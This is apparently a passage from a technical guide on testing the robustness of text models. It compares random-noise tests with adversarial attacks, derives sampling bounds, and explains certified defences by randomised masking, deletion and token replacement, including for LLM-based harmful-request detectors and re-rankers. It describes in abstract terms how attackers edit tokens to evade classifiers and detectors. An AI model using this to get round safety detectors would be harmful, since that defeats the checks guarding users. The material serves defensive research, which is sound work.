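The comparison lacks a control model trained on the same kinds of typo at random positions. Such a model would also have seen broken words and might have improved nearly as much, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing the worst typo. The selection is also only approximate, because HotFlip's formula is less reliable for changes this large. For paraphrases and other variants written by a language model, Cohen and colleagues run the classifier or generator on each candidate and keep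 the one with the highest loss, which is slower but more dependable.

The table measures performance only under character noise. It supports the idea that training on harmful edits helps with ordinary errors, but it doesn't show whether the trained models are harder to attack.

Better learning can look like robustness. On a small set of bank customers' questions, training with adversarial steps in the embedding rows raised one model's accuracy under three kinds of word noise by 17 to 19 points, but it raised accuracy on clean questions by 23.6 points. The model had learned the task better, and someone ranking models by noisy accuracy would have mistaken the gain under noise for robustness.

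### Do attack results predict robustness to noise?

Some testers make the reverse inference, taking a successful attack as a sign that a model would also fail under random disturbances. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) examined this inference on image classifiers, using noise that can be biased towards an attack by any chosen amount.

Suppose an attack has found a perturbation that makes a network misclassify an image, and let v be its direction, scaled to length 1. The method draws a random vector

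ξ = κv + z

where every entry of z comes from a standard normal distribution, then rescales ξ to the size of the original perturbation and adds it to the image. The concentration parameter κ sets how strongly the noise leans towards the attack. At κ = 0 it has no preferred direction, and as κ grows it approaches the attack itself. The share of these noisy images that the network misclassifies is the directional perturbation risk.

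In D dimensions, z has a length of about √D, so the cosine between the noise ξ and the attack's direction is roughly κ / √(D + κ²). For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers, κ must be about 388 for the cosine to reach 0.71. Rossolini uses the fourth root of D as a reference point for κ. For these pictures it is about 20, which gives a cosine of 0.05, so the noise is still almost perpendicular to the attack.

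Rossolini attacked four networks with 2,000 ImageNet pictures and estimated the risk for each picture from 256 noisy copies. The table covers two of the networks, under attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM takes one gradient step, while PGD takes 20 here. DN, Rossolini's own attack, averages the gradient over noisy copies at each step to find directions whose surroundings also cause errors.

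| Network and attack | Attack success | Risk at κ ≈ 20 | κ at which risk reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, FGSM | 96.2% | 18.6% | 26 |
| VGG-16, PGD | 100% | 3.6% | 152 |
| VGG-16, DN | 99.9% | 23.4% | 21 |
| ViT-B, FGSM | 70.1% | 8.1% | 59 |
| ViT-B, PGD | 100% | 1.9% | 202 |
| ViT-B, DN | 87.8% | 8.2% | 44 |

PGD fooled both networks on practically every picture, but the errors it found were so isolated that noise biased slightly towards them rarely caused a mistake. FGSM, a weaker attack, found directions near which mistakes were much more likely. A high attack success rate therefore does not mean that a network is fragile under noise, and the strongest attack can be the least informative about that fragility.

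On a third network, ResNet-50, Rossolini counted an image as broken if any one of up to 700,000 random perturbations caused an error. Even with this many tries, the share of broken images stayed well below the attacks' success rate except when the perturbations were large.

DN's success rate and the risk at κ ≈ 20 rank the four networks in the same order, with VGG-16 highest, followed by ResNet-50, WideResNet-101 and ViT-B. However, both scores start from the directions that DN found, and four networks make a very small test. PGD's success rate could not have been used to rank them, since PGD succeeded on nearly every picture.

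Rossolini also reports rank correlations, but they compare pictures within a network. For small κ, the pictures at risk from slightly directed noise are mostly the same ones at risk from undirected noise, and this agreement falls quickly as κ grows. Such a correlation can be high in every network even if noise and attack rank the networks in opposite orders, so it helps a tester find vulnerable inputs but not choose a model. The network's confidence can also help find these inputs, since at κ = 5 the pictures at high risk were mostly those on which it had been unsure from the start.

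Results from adversarial training give somewhat more support to the idea that models that withstand attacks also withstand noise. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also lowered the error rate under normally distributed noise, and they attribute most of the gain against small attacks to this improvement. Their handwritten-digit network showed no such link, so the connection depends on the task even among images.

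All the experiments with κ use ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, so their numbers should not be applied to text encoders. The method does not carry over directly to text either. It blends two perturbations and rescales the result, but no vocabulary entry lies partway between a random token and the one an attacker chose.

A text version could instead vary the share of edits chosen by the attack. If an attack replaces ten tokens, the tester keeps each replacement with probability λ and draws a random token at the other positions. Setting λ = 0 gives the matched random control, and λ = 1 gives the full attack. In the earlier example with additive effects, the damage would rise steadily from 0.30 to 0.71, reaching about 0.5 at λ = 0.5. If the damage stayed low until nearly all ten replacements were in place, the attack would depend on a combination that random tokens would almost never produce.

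## What can random sampling prove about the worst case?

If a noise test finds no failures, the result limits how many of the untried edits could be harmful, but this limit is looser than it may seem.

### After a clean noise test

Let q be the share of permitted edits that are harmful. As in the calculation for random suffixes, n independent draws all miss them with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If ten of the 610,420 possible single-token replacements in a 20-token text are harmful, 1,000 random draws have about a 1.6 percent chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 183,000 draws.

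The same formula shows how common harmful edits could be after a test that finds no failures. If q were 0.3 percent, there would be only a 5 percent chance that 1,000 draws all missed. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 draws can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that q is below about 0.3 percent. This text could still have up to about 1,800 harmful replacements, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

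The upper limit on q is roughly 3/n after n clean draws, so it falls slowly as draws are added. Getting it below one edit in 610,420 takes about 1.8 million clean draws, three times as many as trying every replacement once. With two replacements there are about 177 billion possible edits, too many to try, and 1,000 clean draws can't rule out that about 530 million of them are harmful.

The limit also applies only to the text and the type of noise tested. If the 1,000 draws are spread over 1,000 texts, the limit covers only the average share of harmful edits across those texts. Testing typos from neighbouring keys gives no limit for typos that use distant letters.

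### Robust to most edits

*Probabilistic robustness* guarantees robustness to most edits instead of all of them. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, the tolerance ρ is the largest share of perturbations that may be harmful. For a loss that varies continuously, such as lost cosine similarity, the maximum is replaced by the smallest value u that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbations.

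A noise test can support this kind of claim with 299 random draws when ρ = 1 percent. If the worst draw loses 0.06 of the similarity, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of edits lose more. For the 20-token text, that 1 percent is about 6,100 replacements, and the test doesn't limit how much similarity they lose. The bound u equals the worst case only when ρ = 0, provided the noise can produce every permitted edit.

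Worst-case training lowers ordinary accuracy, and the argument for tolerating a few failures is that rare perturbations cause much of that loss. On CIFAR-10 images, the training method in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* beat all the competing methods by six percentage points when the goal was to withstand 99 percent of perturbations. This goal is sensible for accidental errors, which rarely fall in the worst 1 percent, but an attacker who can search will look for that 1 percent.

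### Masking the attacker's edit

Randomised smoothing makes random noise part of the model in order to prove a limit on the damage any permitted edit can do. The operator runs a classifier on many randomly corrupted copies of a text and averages the outputs.

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) corrupts copies of a text by masking words. For example, suppose a classifier should label a 200-token complaint, x, as a refund request. To make each copy, a program keeps each token with probability 0.1 and masks the rest. The score g(x) is the probability that the classifier labels a masked copy correctly, and the averaged model is right if g(x) exceeds 0.5.

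Now an attacker changes k tokens. With probability 0.9ᵏ the mask hides all of them, and the masked copy is then the same as one made from the clean text. Let a be the average score over those masks. Over all other masks, let b be the average score for the clean text and b′ the average for the attacked text. Then

g(x) = 0.9ᵏ · a + (1 − 0.9ᵏ) · b

g(x′) = 0.9ᵏ · a + (1 − 0.9ᵏ) · b′

The difference is (1 − 0.9ᵏ)(b − b′). Since b and b′ lie between 0 and 1, the score can fall by at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The table starts from a clean score of 0.9.

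| Tokens changed | Chance that all are masked | Largest possible fall | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The decision is provably safe against changes to any four tokens, but not any five. There are about 6 × 10²⁵ ways to replace four tokens in a 200-token text, and the proof covers them all without a search because the limit depends only on how many tokens change. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses the same property to cover attacks that combine token edits with small changes to continuous data.

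A worst-case guarantee requires heavy noise. If the program masks only half of the tokens, a single changed token stays visible in half of the copies, so even a perfect score could fall to 0.5. Most noise tests use rates too low for any such guarantee at a threshold of 0.5. Even at 90 percent masking, a perfect score guarantees the result against at most six changed tokens.

Zeng and colleagues get a tighter limit by estimating b instead of assuming the worst value, 1. If b is 0.9, the complaint is safe against five changed tokens instead of four. But b depends on which tokens the attacker changes, and an attacker may find positions where it is higher than the estimate, so only b = 1 is safe for every choice. Using their estimates, they report that more than half of the AG-News articles withstand any change to five words, and more than half of the short film reviews in the SST2 dataset withstand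 any change to two.

### Estimating the clean score

A 200-token text has 2²⁰⁰ possible masks, so nobody can compute g(x) exactly. Instead, the operator classifies a random sample of masked copies. The sample may overestimate the score by chance, so the operator needs a lower confidence bound, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution.

If the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 masked copies, the 95 percent lower bound is about 0.883. Subtracting 0.344 for four changed tokens leaves 0.539, so the guarantee covers four changes. If it is right on 90 of 100 copies, the bound is 0.836, and the guarantee covers only three.

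Sampling error therefore affects both this method and an ordinary noise test, but with different consequences. This method uses the sample only to estimate an average, which random sampling does well, and then uses a proof to get from the average to the worst case. Still, at a 95 percent confidence level, it may wrongly certify up to one text in 20.

### The averaged model and its cost

The guarantee applies only to the averaged model. The original classifier, run once on the unmasked complaint, could still fail after one changed token. To get the protection, an operator has to deploy the averaged model and do all the extra runs. Making 1,000 masked copies of each of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO would take 8.8 billion runs of the encoder. The underlying model usually needs fine-tuning on masked text as well, since ordinary training data rarely includes text with nine in ten words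 missing.

Heavier masking covers more edits but lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) lists results for Zeng and colleagues' method on AG-News. As masking rises from 80 to 90 percent, accuracy falls from 92.0 to 91.1 percent and the median number of word changes covered rises from three to five. At 40 percent masking, the listed accuracy is 96.2 percent, with one word change covered. The derivation above, with a threshold of 0.5, cannot give that one-word figure, because a changed word stays visible in 60 percent of the copies, so even a perfect score could fall to 0.4.

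The derivation also assumes that the attacker only substitutes tokens. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out that one inserted word shifts every later word, so the clean and attacked texts no longer match position by position. If the program masks whole words, the proof still covers a typo inside a word, but it doesn't cover a typo that adds a space, because that turns one word into two.

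Their remedy is to delete words at random instead of masking them. If the deletions happen to remove an inserted word, the text that remains could equally have come from the clean version. Let p be the chance of deleting each word, μ₁ a lower bound on the top label's score and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The label is then safe against r insertions, deletions or substitutions of words, where r is the whole-number part of

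log_p ((2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2)

With p = 0.9 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, r is 4, the same as for masking, but the guarantee now covers all three kinds of edit. *Text-CRS* (2023), an earlier method, also claims to cover insertions and deletions, but Huang and colleagues calculate that its guarantee covers zero edits for texts longer than two words.

The tests of deletion covered five classification tasks, with deletion rates of 80 to 95 percent. Each prediction used 1,000 damaged copies of the input, and each guarantee used another 4,000.

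| Task | Average words | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with deletion | Median edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Film reviews lost the most accuracy, perhaps because a single "not" can reverse an opinion. Masking did worse on them, with 86.9 percent accuracy. The guarantees are small. An attacker who may change a tenth of the words in a film review can edit 23, but the median guarantee covers only two. The proof does not establish whether an attack with 23 edits would succeed.

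### Why short texts get no guarantee

Heavy noise works only on texts that repeat their message. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, put a number on this. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose loss removes the meaning that a label depends on. The noise hides all K of them with probability βᴷ, where β is the chance of corrupting each token. If the classifier always misses the right label in those copies, its clean score can be at most

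1 − βᴷ

If "refund" and "reimbursement" are the only words in the complaint that show what the customer wants, K is 2 and the score at 90 percent masking cannot exceed 0.19. A clean score of 0.9 requires K to be at least 22. Search queries are unlikely to score that high, since this noise would mask every token of a seven-token query in 48 percent of copies.

Chen and colleagues tested a detector of harmful requests built on Llama-3-8B. With a quarter of the tokens replaced at random, the guarantee covered 1.06 changed tokens on average. When they repeated each request five times, it covered 6.62. Repetition lengthens a text artificially, so natural documents may gain less.

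A guarantee that covers more changes is not always better. The researchers annotated the original requests and found that these could lose about two tokens on average before they stopped being harmful. A detector that gives the same answer after more changes than that may be ignoring a real change of meaning.

### Masks or random tokens

Random token replacement can also support a proof about the worst case. Suppose the attacker swaps "refund" for "glacier". The noise is equally likely to turn either word into a third word such as "piano", so a copy with "piano" in that position gives no evidence of the swap. Noisy copies of the clean and attacked texts differ only in how often "refund" and "glacier" appear there.

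When one token is changed, the two sets of noisy copies under random replacement overlap by β · V/(V − 1), where V is the vocabulary size. With β = 0.9 and BERT's 30,522 entries, this is 0.90003, compared with 0.9 for masking. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, at the same clean score, threshold and noise rate, random replacement covers at least as many changed tokens as masking, and that the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. The proof requires β to be at most 1 − 1/V, which hardly matters for a large vocabulary.

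The two kinds of noise differ most when the clean score is exactly 1. Random replacement can turn any text into any other of the same length, so a perfect score would mean that the classifier labels every such text correctly and no substitution can succeed. With masking, a perfect score would still guarantee only βᵏ. But no sample can establish a perfect score. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, the 95 percent lower bound on the score is 0.997.

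In practice the clean scores may differ, because a mask shows the model which tokens are missing, while a random token may mislead it. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of noise at a 10 percent rate, using four language models as detectors on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the average number of changed tokens covered.

| Detector | Masks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
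| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Random tokens have no consistent advantage here, and the largest difference favours masks.

Such light noise gives a guarantee only because the threshold is 0.000046 rather than 0.5. At that threshold, the averaged detector flags a request if the underlying detector would flag at least about one in 22,000 noisy copies of it. Raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the guarantee to zero in the configurations checked. The threshold was chosen using harmless prompts, and the paper warns that this does not independently estimate the false alarm rate. Verifying such small scores also took a million noisy copies per request. Using only 10,000 would have lowered the average guarantee for masking from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens in those configurations.

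Some methods add noise to the embedding rows instead. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, use normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, for which the classifier's label is safe within a distance of

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the scores of the two leading labels. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 1.28σ. Ford and colleagues' formula for a linear classifier gives the same distance to the nearest error when 10 percent of noisy copies fail. For the averaged model, this distance is a guaranteed minimum, however curved the original classifier's boundaries are. But it is measured between embedding rows, so it does not translate into a fixed number of arbitrary token edits. It may cover replacing "refund" with a close synonym but not with "glacier".

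### From labels to vectors

These guarantees all concern class labels, as does the one in the more recent *CluCERT* (2025), which replaces masked words with similar ones before averaging. An encoder produces a vector, so it has no class score to keep above a threshold.

The masking argument does extend to vectors. If every vector from the encoder has length 1, then a, b and b′ become average vectors of length at most 1, and b and b′ can be at most 2 apart. With 90 percent masking, changing k tokens therefore moves the averaged vector by at most

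2 · (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

For one changed token, this is 0.2. If the clean averaged vector has length 0.8, its cosine similarity to the attacked vector is at least 0.97 for one changed token and at least 0.51 for four. These figures exclude sampling error, which is harder to bound for hundreds of numbers at once than for a single score.

A brief search found no published certificate of this kind for a text encoder's output vector under token edits, though some exist for images. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) adds Gaussian noise to copies of an image, averages their vectors, and proves that small changes to the image cannot alter whether its nearest neighbour is a correct match. Unlike a proof about a single score, this one has to account for movement in every direction of the embedding space.

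*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies the top result when an image is the query and the candidates are texts with fixed vectors. The best text stays first as long as the cosine between the clean and attacked image vectors remains above a minimum that depends on the competing texts. For vectors of length 1, geometry gives this minimum for one competitor as

√(1 − m² / (2 − 2ρ))

where m is the best text's lead in cosine similarity and ρ is the cosine between the two texts' vectors.

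The same geometry applies when the query is a text. Suppose a company uses the 200-token complaint to find the most relevant help page, the best page leads the next by 0.02, and the two pages' vectors have a cosine of 0.5. The order is guaranteed only if the complaint's vector keeps a similarity above 0.9998 to the original. The masking argument guarantees only 0.97 after one changed token. That proves the vector moves little, but it protects the top page only if its lead is more than 0.25.

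*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) certifies the ranking directly. It covers re-rankers, which score a query and a document by reading them together rather than by comparing separate vectors. The attacker edits a low-ranked document to lift it into the top results. An earlier method, CertDR, covers only swaps from a list of synonyms that the defender knows in advance. RobustMask instead masks random words and allows any replacement. Liu and colleagues claim to certify more than 20 percent of the candidates in the top ten against changes to as much as 30 percent of the text, while lowering ranking quality by 1 to 2 percent.

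The published proof does not seem to support that claim. By the masking argument, a document's score can rise by at most the share of masks that leave a changed word visible, times the average score in those cases. For a 58-word passage with 17 changed words and five words left visible, that share is 0.84. The formula in *RobustMask* also multiplies this limit by the probability of drawing one particular mask, about 1 in 4.6 million, although the average over masks already includes it. The extra factor reduces the limit almost to zero, so nearly any lead would appear safe. Liu and colleagues also estimate the average score from randomly chosen positions, whereas an attacker would choose the words and positions that raise it most.
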